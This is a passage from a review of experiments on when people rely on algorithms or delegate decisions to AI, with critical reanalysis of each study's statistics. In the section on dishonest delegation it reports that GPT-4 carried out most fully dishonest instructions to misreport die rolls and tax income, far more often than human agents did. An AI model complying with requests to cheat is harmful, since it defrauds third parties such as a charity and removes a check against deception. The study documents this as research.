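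The students first worked through 50 rounds of a tedious coding task. Half of them received a €5 note and then faced an investment decision in which they could lose €3. The other half earned €2 and could gain €3. They could leave the decision to an automated investment adviser, which had a 30% chance of the worse outcome, or to a human expert, who had a 40% chance. Everyone would finish with either €2 or €5, averaging €4.10 with the automated adviser and €3.80 with the expert.

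Of the students who faced a loss, 23% chose the human expert, compared with 9% of those who could make a gain (*p* = 0.007). Bizer and colleagues interpret this as further evidence that aversion grows with the severity of the consequences, since losing hard-earned money feels worse than missing a bonus. The difference is similar in direction and size to the one in the company experiment, and these students were deciding about their own money. But the sums at stake were the same in both groups, so the experiment varied how people saw the outcome, not how large it was. The two experiments also shared a laboratory and some researchers, which makes this one less useful as an independent check.

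The students in the company experiment may have reacted more to the threat of ruin than to the importance of the decision. The possible gain and loss were equally small in the mild version, but in the severe version the loss was worse than the gain was good, because failure could destroy the company. A third version, with a very large possible gain and only a small possible loss, would help to distinguish these explanations.

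Results from other laboratories are less consistent. Bizer and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Lin and others in which the difference between gains and losses affected people's trust in human advice but not in a computer's. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova varied how much harm an algorithm's error did, such as wrongly refusing someone a job or a loan. According to Filiz and colleagues, the amount of harm made no difference to people's reactions. Filiz's group points out that participants in that study had no financial reason to prefer the algorithm and no clear sign that it was more reliable. These differences are real, but they don't explain why severity should matter only when the algorithm is known to be better.

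### What choosing the consultant means

A larger share of students rejected the program when the consequences were severe, but 52 of 75 (69%) still followed the success rates and chose it. In the earlier experiment, students divided almost evenly on the serious tasks, and a majority chose the human experts only for the criminal case files, by 12 to 10.

Some students who chose the consultant may have doubted that a 70% success rate for "such decisions" would hold when a company's survival was at stake. The control questions tested only whether they remembered the figure, not whether they believed it. Others may have accepted the figure but still disliked having a program decide something so important. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) draws this distinction between aversion based on beliefs about ability and aversion based on a dislike of selecting algorithms.

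The descriptions also favoured the consultant, who was "experienced and highly respected" and had specialised in this type of decision for many years, while the program was merely designed for it. When the stakes are high, people may prefer an adviser with a reputation, whether or not the alternative is a machine. To test this, researchers could offer a choice between a famous consultant who is right 60% of the time and an unknown one who is right 70% of the time. If severe consequences shifted people towards the famous consultant by the same 13 points, reputation could explain the original effect without any aversion to algorithms.

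The students chose between a program and a human consultant, not between the program and their own judgement. The company had no expertise of its own, and the instructions required it to follow the adviser's recommendation. The students were therefore choosing who would in effect make the decision, which is closer to delegation than to reliance on advice. They never saw a recommendation, so the experiment could not measure a switch rate. Someone who preferred the consultant might still accept most of a program's suggestions after seeing them, particularly if the only alternative were to work out the answer alone.

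### Whether aversion is strongest where it costs most

The subtitle of the 2024 working paper states that algorithm aversion "occurs most often when it is most harmful". This is a claim about both frequency and harm. Suppose success is worth 1 more to the company than failure in the mild version and 100 more in the severe one. Choosing the consultant lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, so the company loses an average of 0.1 in the mild version and 10 in the severe one.

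In the mild version, 17.3% of students chose the consultant, and the average loss per student was about 0.017. In the severe version, 30.7% did, and the average loss was 3.07. It would have been 1.73 if the share had stayed at 17.3%. The higher stakes alone therefore account for a little over half of the increase, and the change in behaviour accounts for the rest. Algorithm aversion would be most harmful in grave decisions even if it were equally common or somewhat less common there than in other decisions.

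However, these losses fall on an imaginary company. The students' own expected loss from choosing the consultant was ten cents in both versions. The severe version may have made them more uneasy about using a program, but avoiding it cost them no more. In a real company, the expected loss would rise with the stakes, at least for a manager whose job or savings depended on the result, and some of the students who gave up ten cents to use the consultant might then choose the program.

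The 2026 article no longer uses the word "tragedy", and Filiz and colleagues list the equal payments as a limitation. They argue that different payments would have made no sense in this design because each student saw only one version and could not have noticed the difference. That argument is doubtful, because a student can care more about €50 than about €1 without knowing what others earn. Experiments that change participants' own payoffs depend on this.

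They propose a future experiment in which each person makes both decisions, with a higher payment for the severe one. It would need fewer people because it would compare each person's two choices. But participants could easily guess what the researchers were studying. Researchers also could not separate the effect of the money from that of the description unless some participants received the higher payment for the mild decision as well.

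## Stakes raised by money, accountability and imagined importance

The Wolfsburg students earned the same euro whether or not the company's survival was at stake. In other experiments on civilian tasks, participants could lose their own money, expected an outsider to examine their answer, or judged for themselves how important a decision was. In some of these experiments, people relied on algorithms more when the stakes were higher, but in others they used the advice no better or trusted it less.

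### Losing a bonus for each mistake

In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or written to deceive. The workers judged each of 16 reviews, saw an AI system's answer, and then kept or changed their own. The system classified 86% of reviews correctly overall, but Haduong and Smith picked a sample of 18, including two practice reviews, in which it was wrong on nine. They did not tell the workers how accurate it was.

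In Haduong and Smith's experiment, 40 workers expected a fixed payment, and another 45 could earn a bonus but lost part of it for every wrong answer. Each mistake cost them 80 cents of a possible $2 on eight high-stakes reviews, and 10 cents of a possible $1 on eight low-stakes reviews. The researchers presented the payment as a loss to increase the pressure.

The workers who could lose money changed 16.3% of their answers after seeing the advice, compared with 11.6% for those on fixed pay. On the high-stakes reviews, they also corrected a larger share of their own mistakes when the system was right, a measure called relative AI reliance (*p* = 0.008). They were about as likely as the fixed-pay workers to keep a right answer when the system was wrong (*p* = 0.995). But on the low-stakes reviews, they kept fewer of their right answers than the fixed-pay workers (*p* = 0.013) and did not correct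 significantly more of their mistakes. Haduong and Smith concluded that people use AI advice more appropriately when the stakes are high.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The difference in relative AI reliance was tiny, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.023. If we repeatedly drew one result from each group, the high-stakes result would be higher only 2.3 percentage points more often than it was lower. Such a small difference among 85 people would normally be impossible to tell from chance. The test probably treated each worker's answers as if they came from different people, which makes a result look more certain than it is. Haduong and Smith also seem to have used the same eight reviews as the high-stakes set throughout, so the reviews themselves could explain part of the difference.

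The workers did not become more accurate either. Their final answers were right 48% of the time both on fixed pay and on the high-stakes reviews, no better than tossing a coin. At that accuracy, most of them would have lost the whole $2, since three mistakes in eight were enough. They spent slightly longer considering the advice when more money was at stake, 69 seconds on average instead of 63, but the times varied so much that this difference could easily be due to chance.

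Another 76 workers did the same task with an explanation that highlighted in colour the words that had influenced the system's answer. Workers were no longer significantly better at correcting mistakes when the stakes were high (*p* = 0.553). As before, workers who could lose money kept fewer of their right answers on the low-stakes reviews than those on fixed pay (*p* = 0.009). Haduong and Smith suspect that the highlighting made the system too persuasive.

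In 2025 Haduong and Smith revised the paper around a larger experiment, in which 302 people from another online platform, Prolific, each judged 24 reviews. The new experiment compared a bonus for good performance, a deduction for mistakes, and a bonus combined with a 30-second time limit, whereas the earlier one had compared large losses with small ones. Haduong and Smith also added explanations written by ChatGPT. They changed their conclusion, now reporting mixed effects, with the worst results under time pressure.

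In their text, they identify only the type of explanation as a predictor of relative self-reliance, the share of right answers that people keep when the advice is wrong. But their regression table shows that this share also fell under pressure (a coefficient of −0.043, *p* < 0.001). The overall accuracy of people's final answers also fell (−0.016, *p* = 0.007), as did, less clearly, the share of their own mistakes that they corrected when the advice was right (−0.022, *p* = 0.078).

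The revision deserves more weight than the first version because it has more participants and more reviews per person, and its statistical model accounts for each person giving many answers. However, the model has a single coefficient for pressure, so it does not show how much of the decline came from the time limit. A larger loss can justify more checking, but people who have only 30 seconds may be unable to do it. Together, the two versions give little reason to think that a bigger financial penalty makes people better at telling right advice from wrong.

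### Answering to a loan officer

People may also feel that more is at stake when someone else will examine their decision. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) varied this accountability, which they define as the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone who may judge it. They asked 410 online workers to imagine owning a house and to estimate its value from photographs, basic facts and the prices of similar houses. About half needed the estimate to decide whether to sell (an operating decision). The others had to state it on an application for a small business loan (a reporting decision).

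After giving a first estimate, each worker received advice from either a human estate agent called Val Jones or an online valuation algorithm called eValEstate. Some also learned that 90% of the adviser's valuations were within $5,000 of the sale price. The advice was always 6% below the worker's own estimate, so someone who started at $300,000 received a valuation of $282,000. The average weight of advice, from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it, was as follows:

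| Adviser | Stated accuracy | Deciding whether to sell | Applying for a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estate agent | None | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Estate agent | 90% | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Algorithm | None | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Algorithm | 90% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

When the algorithm's accuracy was not stated, the workers gave it much more weight for the loan application than for the decision to sell (*p* < 0.01). A worker whose first estimate was $300,000 would on average lower it by about $13,000 for the loan and $9,500 for the sale. The workers gave the estate agent the same weight for both purposes.

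Aghazadeh and colleagues had not predicted this result. They suggest that people who must answer to others prefer a source that looks impartial, and they tested this idea on another 101 workers, all filling in the loan application. Workers told to be objective chose the algorithm over the agent 54% of the time, compared with 37% for those told to be accurate, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. On average, these workers thought that humans were more prone to bias and that algorithms were more prone to error, though the second difference was less clear. Fear of blame could therefore make people rely more on an algorithm if they expect a reviewer to worry more about bias than about mistakes.

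Aghazadeh and colleagues expected people under scrutiny to notice that a stated accuracy of 90% falls short of 100%, and to hold the shortfall against an algorithm more than against a person. On the loan application, stating the accuracy raised the weight of the agent's advice from 0.58 to 0.79 but hardly changed the weight of the algorithm's. Another possible explanation is that the algorithm's weight was already close to the most that people will give any adviser, although the agent's 0.79 shows that it could have gone a little higher. The statistical support is also modest. The reported *p*-value of 0.02 for the predicted pattern counts only deviations in the expected direction, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05.

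The clearest result in the table is that the weight of advice, averaged over all the other conditions, was higher for the loan application (0.70) than for the sale (0.61, *p* < 0.01). It rose from 0.59 to 0.71 for the algorithm and from 0.62 to 0.68 for the agent, but the difference between these increases was not significant (*p* = 0.40). Accountability thus seems to have made people more willing to take advice from either source. The evidence that it increases the weight of the algorithm's advice more than the agent's comes from the conditions without a stated accuracy, where comparing the four averages gives a *p*-value of about 0.05.

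This comparison avoids the main weakness of the Wolfsburg group's six tasks, because everyone valued the same house from the same information. But the result is harder to interpret because the advice was always lower than the worker's own estimate. An owner who hopes to sell has a reason to resist a low valuation, while some loan applicants may have lowered their estimates because they worried about overstating a figure on a legal document, not because they trusted the adviser. Caution alone would not explain why workers who had no accuracy figure gave the agent's advice the same weight for both purposes. Researchers could separate caution from trust by giving half the participants advice above their first estimate. Cautious applicants would then follow the low valuations but not the high ones.

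The pressure was also mild. Workers received $1 whatever they wrote, and no loan officer ever read their answers. Aghazadeh and colleagues asked workers how concerned they had been about justifying their use of the advice. On a seven-point scale, the loan applicants averaged 3.82 and the sellers 3.44. The experiment also cannot show whether the extra reliance was appropriate, because the adviser's valuation depended on the worker's own estimate. Two workers who valued the same house at $300,000 and $400,000 would have received valuations of $282,000 and $376,000.

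### When people rate the importance of a decision themselves

The Wolfsburg students turned to the human expert more often when the consequences were severe. Saragih and Morrison, psychologists in Australia, found the opposite. They gave 218 people hypothetical scenarios about choosing a taxi route, a film, a restaurant, a medical treatment, a savings strategy and a way to evacuate from a bush fire. In each, an algorithm had previously performed as well as a human expert, better or far better. Participants rated how significant the decision was and how likely they would be to choose the algorithm's advice over the expert's.

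Saragih and Morrison used the significance ratings to divide the scenarios into low and high stakes. People were more willing to accept the algorithm's advice when the decision was more significant and when the algorithm's record was better. The two factors reinforced each other, so when the algorithm had performed far better than the expert, people were more willing to accept its advice in high-stakes scenarios than in low-stakes ones.

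One possible reason for the conflict with the Wolfsburg results is that Saragih and Morrison measured a stated intention. Saying that one would follow the better adviser sounds sensible and puts no money at risk, whereas the Wolfsburg students gave up an average of ten cents if they chose the worse one. But ten cents is a small loss, and the form of the answer may matter more. A rating can rise from "fairly likely" to "very likely" without changing what a person would choose, so average acceptance could increase even if the same share of people would still pick the human.

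Both groups of researchers told participants how well the algorithm performed, so knowing its accuracy cannot by itself explain the conflicting results. But the Wolfsburg program was only modestly better than the consultant. If people require a larger advantage before they let a machine make a serious decision, higher stakes could make them less willing to accept a slightly better algorithm and more willing to accept a far better one.

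A simple calculation shows why the size of the margin might matter. Suppose someone dislikes using an algorithm as much as losing 5 units of value. If success is worth 10 units, an algorithm that succeeds ten percentage points more often than a human is worth only 1 unit more, so they will choose the human. If success is worth 100 units, the algorithm is worth 10 units more, so they will choose the algorithm. With an advantage of 30 percentage points, the algorithm would be worth 3 units more in the lower-stakes decision and 30 more in the higher-stakes one. If dislike of algorithms varies from person to person but not with the stakes, acceptance would tend to rise with the importance of the decision, as it did for Saragih and Morrison.

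The Wolfsburg result requires a different assumption, either that the students' unease about the program grew faster than the value of its better advice, or that they thought mainly about their own ten cents, which stayed the same. Researchers could test these explanations by describing the same company decision as minor or severe and letting people choose between a consultant who is right 60% of the time and a program that is right either 70% or 90% of the time. If the program's margin over the consultant explains the conflicting results, severe consequences should make people more likely to choose the consultant when the program is right 70% of the time, and more likely to choose the program when it is right 90% of the time.

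The choice of tasks is at least as plausible an explanation for the opposite results. Choosing a film depends on personal taste, while an evacuation route depends on wind, roads and the position of the fire, which people may expect a computer to handle well. The Wolfsburg group's serious tasks included assessing criminal case files, where many people would want human judgement. Saragih and Morrison's scenarios and the six Wolfsburg tasks thus differed in far more than their importance. The Wolfsburg experiment with a single decision avoids this problem, so it is better evidence on severity, though imprecise.

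### One severe mistake, early or late

Consequences may also affect how people judge an aid after seeing it fail. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 online participants to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators looking for images harmful to children. Each participant saw an AI system classify 14 images and then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5.

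The system made either no mistakes or one, which came on the first image, on the last or at a random point. Every mistake was a false alarm, in which the system classified something harmless as dangerous. The researchers had asked 117 other people to rate candidate images to decide which false alarms were severe and which were minor.

Trust averaged 3.03 in the severe conditions and 3.27 in the minor ones (*p* = 0.039). One participant explained their distrust by writing, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came on the last image, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came last. The system was right on 13 of 14 images regardless of when the mistake came. Freel and colleagues attribute the effect of timing to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events too much weight. People who saw an early mistake also saw the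 system get the later images right.

That participant's view may be reasonable. If one severe false alarm could lead to deaths, a system that is right 93% of the time may still be unfit for use, and someone can think so without misjudging its accuracy. A single question about trust cannot distinguish this view from a belief that the system will make many more mistakes than that.

Average trust did not differ significantly between the military and social media roles, but Freel and colleagues argue that people were less forgiving in the military role. In that role, a severe mistake on the last image lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with a system that made no mistakes (*p* = 0.0003). In the social media role, the drop was 0.55 points and was not significant (*p* = 0.34).

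This contrast is misleading. The experiment had 16 conditions, which make 120 possible pairs, and Freel and colleagues corrected for chance findings by multiplying each *p*-value by the number of comparisons. Without that correction, the drop in the social media role would have a *p*-value of about 0.003. Testing whether trust fell further in one role than in the other requires comparing the two drops directly. They differ by 0.30 points, and judging by the published figures, that difference has a *p*-value of roughly 0.24. A severe late mistake therefore probably reduced trust in both roles, and the data do not establish that the military setting made the loss worse.

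Freel and colleagues measured trust rather than reliance, so an operator who gave the system a low rating might still have followed its next classification. They also left out missed threats. An operator who has just seen a system miss a weapon might become more willing to act on its warnings, for fear of another miss, even while trusting it less.

### Difficulty as a hidden cause

High-stakes tasks are often also harder. Reading a brain scan takes more skill than choosing a recipe, so people might rely on an algorithm for the scan because they doubt their own ability, regardless of how serious a mistake would be.

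Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, varied difficulty but not the stakes. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments with 1,500 participants in total. Participants estimated the number of people in each of ten photographs, received advice and then estimated again. Five photographs showed large crowds. The other five were enlarged corners of large crowd scenes, so they looked similar but had fewer people to count. The crowds ranged from 15 to 5,000 people.

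In the first experiment, the advice was always the correct number. Some participants learned that it came from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images, and others learned that it was the average guess of 5,000 people. The weight of advice was about 0.15 higher on the hard photographs than on the easy ones. On the easy photographs, participants gave the algorithm 0.108 more weight than the crowd, and this preference grew by 0.036 on the hard ones.

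The second experiment gave each participant advice from both the algorithm and the crowd. Participants showed no significant preference for the algorithm on easy photographs, but the extra weight they gave it over the crowd was 0.038 larger on hard ones. In the third experiment, half the advice was twice the true number. The extra weight for the algorithm was again larger on hard photographs, by 0.037. Bad advice lowered the weight people gave to the crowd by 11 percentage points and to the algorithm by more than 14.

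Difficulty had a fairly large effect on how much people used advice from any source, and a small additional effect on how much they used algorithms. The additional effect was consistent across the three experiments, but all three used the same counting task. Bogert and colleagues acknowledge that Logg's group found no effect of difficulty on the preference for algorithms, and that another team found that people relied on algorithms less as tasks became harder. They also suggest that people may be less comfortable with algorithms in tasks that call for subjective judgement.

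Even so, effects of this size could easily distort an experiment on stakes. Suppose one group estimates the number of guests at a small party for the caterers, and another estimates the number of people in a packed stadium for an evacuation. If the harder task increases reliance as much as it did in the first counting experiment, the algorithm's advice will get about 0.17 more weight for the stadium even if the stakes have no effect. If the higher stakes reduce that weight by 0.10, the advice will still get about 0.07 more weight for the stadium than for the party. A researcher who overlooked the difference in difficulty would then conclude that higher stakes increase reliance, when they actually reduce it.

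Relying more on an algorithm when a task is harder may be reasonable. If a person's errors and the algorithm's are independent and typically equal in size, the best weight of advice is 0.5. If a harder photograph doubles the person's errors but not the algorithm's, the best weight rises to 0.8, but if it doubles both, the best weight remains 0.5. The counting participants did well to move further towards advice that was exactly right, but people who assume that an algorithm stays accurate on every hard case will rely on it too much when those cases also increase its errors.

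Difficulty could account for part of Saragih and Morrison's result, since planning an escape from a bush fire is probably harder than picking a restaurant. It is a poor explanation for the Wolfsburg group's results on its six tasks. Medical scans and criminal case files are difficult, so if the counting results applied to them, students should have favoured the algorithm more on the serious tasks, but they favoured it less. Either something else outweighed the effect of difficulty, or the effect doesn't extend to choosing whether a person or an algorithm will do the whole job.

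Using identical materials keeps the actual difficulty constant, as it did with the house, but the same image may still *feel* harder to someone who thinks that lives depend on the answer. That would be one way stakes affect reliance, so researchers should measure it rather than try to remove it. Bogert and colleagues asked participants how confident they were before showing them any advice. If describing the stakes as grave lowered this confidence on identical images, and people whose confidence fell also gave the advice more weight, self-doubt would be a likely reason for the extra reliance.

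## Handing moral decisions to a machine

People can judge an adviser on house prices or crowd sizes by its accuracy, but many moral decisions have no answer that everyone accepts. Someone facing a moral decision may also want to avoid guilt or blame as much as to choose well. When researchers ask whether machines should make moral decisions, people generally object. Yet some people will hand over a moral decision of their own, and in the largest experiments they did so more often when they could give it to a machine than when they could give it to a stranger.

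### Objections to moral machines

In 2018 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that people disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. According to Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, Bigman and Gray attributed this to people's belief that moral decisions require a complete mind, able to think and feel, and that machines lack one. Keeping a human in control reduced the objection somewhat. But the participants were judging imaginary cases, and none of them had to make the decision if the machine did not.

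In a laboratory experiment by Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, people were reluctant to let an algorithm do a mathematical task when the result affected someone else's pay. Observers also rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than for delegating to a person. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) note in *Hiding Behind Machines* that this experiment measured how much people trusted the algorithm and how useful they thought it was, but could not establish why they avoided it.

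In a 2022 study by Johanna Jauernig, Uhl and Gari Walkowitz, participants preferred a human with discretion to an algorithm that strictly applied principles of fairness, apparently because they valued the human's freedom to depart from them.

### Delegating a charitable donation

Hüholt and the economist Nora Szech gave 800 participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe, a moral choice between two donations. One was $5 for a mosquito net that would protect one child from malaria, and the other was $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The net was already selected, so participants had to act to help more children, as in the "trolley problem", a thought experiment in which someone can divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several. The researchers made the chosen donation for one participant in ten, and the choice did not affect participants' own pay.

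Participants could delegate the decision instead of choosing. Half could delegate to an AI and the other half to another participant, whose own choice would then count. Those who delegated never found out which charity received the money. Of the people offered an AI, 17% delegated, compared with 6.75% of those offered a person (*p* < 0.001).

Describing the same decision more grimly made little difference to how often people delegated it. Some participants chose which of two donation vouchers to destroy, while others chose which charity to support. Overall, 12.6% of those destroying a voucher delegated the decision, compared with 11.2% of those giving a donation. Among participants offered an AI, the figures were 16.2% and 17.7%.

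Hüholt then repeated the experiment with 4,843 people in Germany and the United States and varied whether the donation was real. This is the most direct evidence on how consequences affect moral delegation. The table gives the share of people who delegated:

| Available delegate | Hypothetical donation | Real donation |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 20.7% | 15.9% |
| An AI | 25.9% | 29.7% |

Real consequences made people more willing to delegate to the AI (*p* = 0.036) and less willing to delegate to a person (*p* = 0.003). These changes almost cancelled out, so the overall rate of delegation was about 23% whether or not the donation had real consequences.

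Delegation to the AI rose by a modest 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0 to 7). People who kept a real decision then had to pick a charity, while those who kept a hypothetical one did not. This extra work could have encouraged delegation in the real version, but it should have done so whether the delegate was an AI or a person, so it cannot easily explain why delegation to a person fell.

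Although participants delegated more often to an AI than to a person, about 70% of those offered an AI kept the decision when the donation was real. Participants were more likely to delegate if they found the decision hard. Across the whole experiment, 40.7% of those who rated it "very difficult" delegated it, compared with 16.5% of those who rated it "very easy".

### Responsibility and convenient beliefs

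Hüholt's explanation is that an AI lets people shed responsibility while believing they have done the right thing. She asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how responsible they wanted to be, how responsible they felt and how morally obligated they felt, then averaged their answers. With an AI available, people who kept the decision averaged 4.13 and people who delegated it averaged 3.13. With a person available, the averages were 3.97 and 3.21. The gap between those who kept the decision and those who delegated it was therefore larger when the delegate was an AI.

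These figures cannot show that delegation caused the drop, as Hüholt acknowledges, because people who already felt little responsibility may have been more likely to delegate. Comparing everyone offered an AI with everyone offered a person avoids this problem, because the offers were assigned at random. If delegation had caused both drops entirely, people offered an AI should have averaged about 0.14 points lower, because more of them delegated and delegating reduced their sense of responsibility more. Weighting the published averages by the share who delegated gives 3.85 for people offered an AI and 3.83 for people offered a person. Much of the apparent effect may therefore come from who chose to delegate.

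The reasons the Karlsruhe students gave also complicate the explanation. Hüholt's percentages imply that 68 of the 400 students offered the AI delegated to it. Of these, 30 wrote that it would make a better decision and 13 that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the 400 students offered a person, 27 delegated. One of them expected a better decision and 12 wanted to hand over responsibility. The wish to hand over responsibility was therefore about equally common in both groups of 400. Most of the extra delegation to the AI came from students who said it would make a better decision.

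They had little basis for saying so, because Hüholt had told them nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was. The AI was a neural network trained to reproduce the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so it would have chosen much as the human delegates did.

Hüholt suspects that people talked themselves into this belief because it justified delegating. She tested this in the larger experiment by asking all participants whether an AI could make good decisions of this kind. People who could delegate a real donation to an AI rated its ability at 2.81 out of 5, compared with 2.63 for those with a hypothetical donation (*p* < 0.001). People who could delegate only to a person rated an AI's ability at 2.47 whether the donation was real or not.

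This is better evidence than the responsibility ratings because people were randomly assigned to versions, so those who already admired AI could not have chosen the one with the real donation. But the difference is only 0.18 points, and even the highest average was below the middle of the scale. Participants may also have rated the AI higher without deceiving themselves, because they assumed that researchers would not let an incompetent program direct real money. Researchers could check this by asking bystanders, who read the same instructions but have no decision to avoid, to rate the AI. If the bystanders' ratings also rose when the money was real, self-deception would not be needed to explain the result.

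Such beliefs could do less harm if people were willing to examine the machine's decision. In two further experiments, with 393 and 492 participants, Hüholt showed people an AI's decision in either a trolley-type dilemma or a matched case that involved only damage to property. They could then read an explanation of the decision, which took no longer than declining it. Most people asked for the explanation, about equally often in the moral and property cases. Moral cases made people more anxious and more inclined to defend their existing view, and those inclined to defend it were less likely to read the explanation. People also asked for the explanation less often when the AI's decision matched their own view. Reading it had no consequences, so the result does not show how carefully someone would check a decision that they could still reverse.

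### Avoiding blame for a bad outcome

A person might also delegate to escape other people's judgement. Feier and colleagues tested whether this works, using 149 participants at a German university in 2019. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's payment. The agent was either a third participant or an algorithm that made as many errors as the participants did. The computer drew one of the chosen answers at random, and the recipient got extra money only if it was right.

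The affected people stated in advance how much they would add to or deduct from the decision-maker's pay in each possible case, up to €4. After a failure, their average payments were as follows:

| Available agent | Decider used own answers | Decider delegated | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | €0.73 | €0.83 | 0.56 |
| An algorithm | €0.85 | €1.30 | 0.04 |

Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people. However, the people affected by the decisions added money on average even after a failure, so the lighter punishment was a larger reward. When the outcome was good, they rewarded delegation and personal effort about equally, whether the available delegate was a machine or a person.

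The conclusion also rests on one difference being statistically significant and the other not. The benefit from delegating was 44 cents with the algorithm and 10 cents with a person. Comparing those benefits directly, using the published figures, gives a *p*-value of about 0.2, so chance could easily produce the gap between them. The gap is also in the opposite direction from Gogoll and Uhl's earlier finding that people rewarded delegation to machines less.

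The more puzzles participants thought they had got wrong, the more likely they were to delegate. This was the best predictor of delegation, so they do not seem to have delegated to avoid blame. In total, 56.2% delegated to the algorithm and 46.1% to a person. Feier and colleagues treat these shares as similar because the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.28). But Hüholt found a similar gap of about ten percentage points with far more participants. An experiment with 149 participants could not reliably detect a gap of that size, so Feier and colleagues' result is compatible with hers.

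### Telling a machine to cheat

People in the donation experiments had nothing to gain from delegating except relief from a hard choice. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied delegation when people could profit from it. In their first experiment, 597 participants watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported. An honest report would earn about 35 cents on average, while reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

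Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had to instruct a machine to do it in one of three ways:

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Specified what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of earlier reports | About 50% |
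| A machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

The range in the last row covers this experiment and a second one with 801 participants. It comes from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. Köbis and colleagues argue that most people want to see themselves as honest, so they cheat more when they can get a machine to do it without telling it exactly how. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine, which makes the cheating easier to deny than if they had written a rule to report every 1 as a 6.

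The low rate of honesty with the dial is, by itself, weak evidence that people wanted to cheat. The dial had seven settings, so if only the accuracy end counted as honest, a person who picked a setting at random would count as honest about 14% of the time. But between a third and a half of the dishonest participants cheated to the fullest extent. If they had picked at random among the other six settings, only about one in six would have done so. Many must therefore have been aiming for the money.

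In the second experiment, participants could report the rolls themselves or have the machine do it. Köbis and colleagues expected more people to delegate when the method was vaguer, because they could then cheat without openly asking for it. About half delegated regardless of the method, although vagueness did change what they asked the machine to do.

When people had to put the request into words, they were about as honest with a machine agent as with a human one. In a third experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no significant difference between the two agents (*p* = 0.12). When the researchers replaced the die with a tax on earnings, paid to the Red Cross, people wanted a human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and a machine to declare 82.9%, a small but significant difference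 (*p* = 0.001).

The human and machine agents behaved much less alike. In the die task, GPT-4, an early OpenAI language model, carried out 93% of the fully dishonest instructions, while people carried out 42%, even though obeying could earn them a bonus. In the tax task, the figures were 61% and 26%. Newer models may refuse more or less often than GPT-4. But where a machine complies more often than a person would, delegating to it can increase cheating even if the requests stay the same, because it removes someone who might have refused.

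Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, examined selfishness that breaks no rule. They used a dictator game, in which one person divides $10 with another, who has to accept the result. The person dividing the money could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% did so, although it made the experiment take much longer, and they gave significantly less than those who did not use ChatGPT.

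Tontrup and Sprigman let people choose whether to involve ChatGPT, and found that those with a more generous disposition were more likely to do so than those who mainly looked after themselves. This is evidence against the explanation that payments were lower simply because selfish people liked using ChatGPT. People who thought that an AI bore more of the responsibility were also more likely to involve it. These results fit the idea that delegation appeals most to people who would otherwise feel guilty about keeping the money. The researchers also ran a version in which an ordinary computer program followed the same steps in place of ChatGPT, to separate the effect of an apparent agent from that of using any software.

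### "Maximize profit" or "maximize cheating"

The methods of instruction in the die experiments differed in several ways, including the number of options and how much people knew about what the machine would do. The dial was also the only method with a flattering description, since maximizing profit seems hardly wrong in a paid experiment. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, therefore gave everyone the dial and changed only its wording and the accompanying information. Of the experiments on moral delegation, theirs comes closest to isolating the effect of moral framing.

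All 788 participants had to let an algorithm report their ten rolls, and they chose its setting on a slider from 1 to 7. The ends of the slider were labelled "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" for half of them, and "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" for the other half. The algorithm worked the same way under both sets of labels. At setting 1 it reported every roll truthfully, which earned 35 pence, and at setting 7 it reported ten sixes, which earned 60 pence. The settings in between earned 39, 43, 48, 52 and 56 pence.

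| Result | "Accuracy" to "profit" | "Honesty" to "cheating" |
|---|---|---|
| Average setting | 4.80 | 3.56 |
| Chose full honesty (setting 1) | 11% | 30% |
| Chose maximum cheating (setting 7) | 31% | 20% |
| Average bonus | 51 pence | 46 pence |

The difference in the average setting was statistically significant (*p* < 0.001) and moderately large, at a little under 0.6 standard deviations. An honest report would have earned 35 pence, and the moral wording reduced the average gain above that amount from about 16 pence to about 11. Even with the moral wording, one person in five chose a setting labelled "maximize cheating".

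Engelmann and colleagues also gave half of the participants in each group a table that showed what the algorithm would report at any setting they tried. The average setting was 4.28 with the table and 4.09 without it (*p* = 0.29), so knowing what the algorithm would do did not make people more honest. Participants with the table did pay attention to it. They tried 7.5 settings on average before deciding, compared with 2.8 for the others, and predicted the algorithm's reports more accurately.

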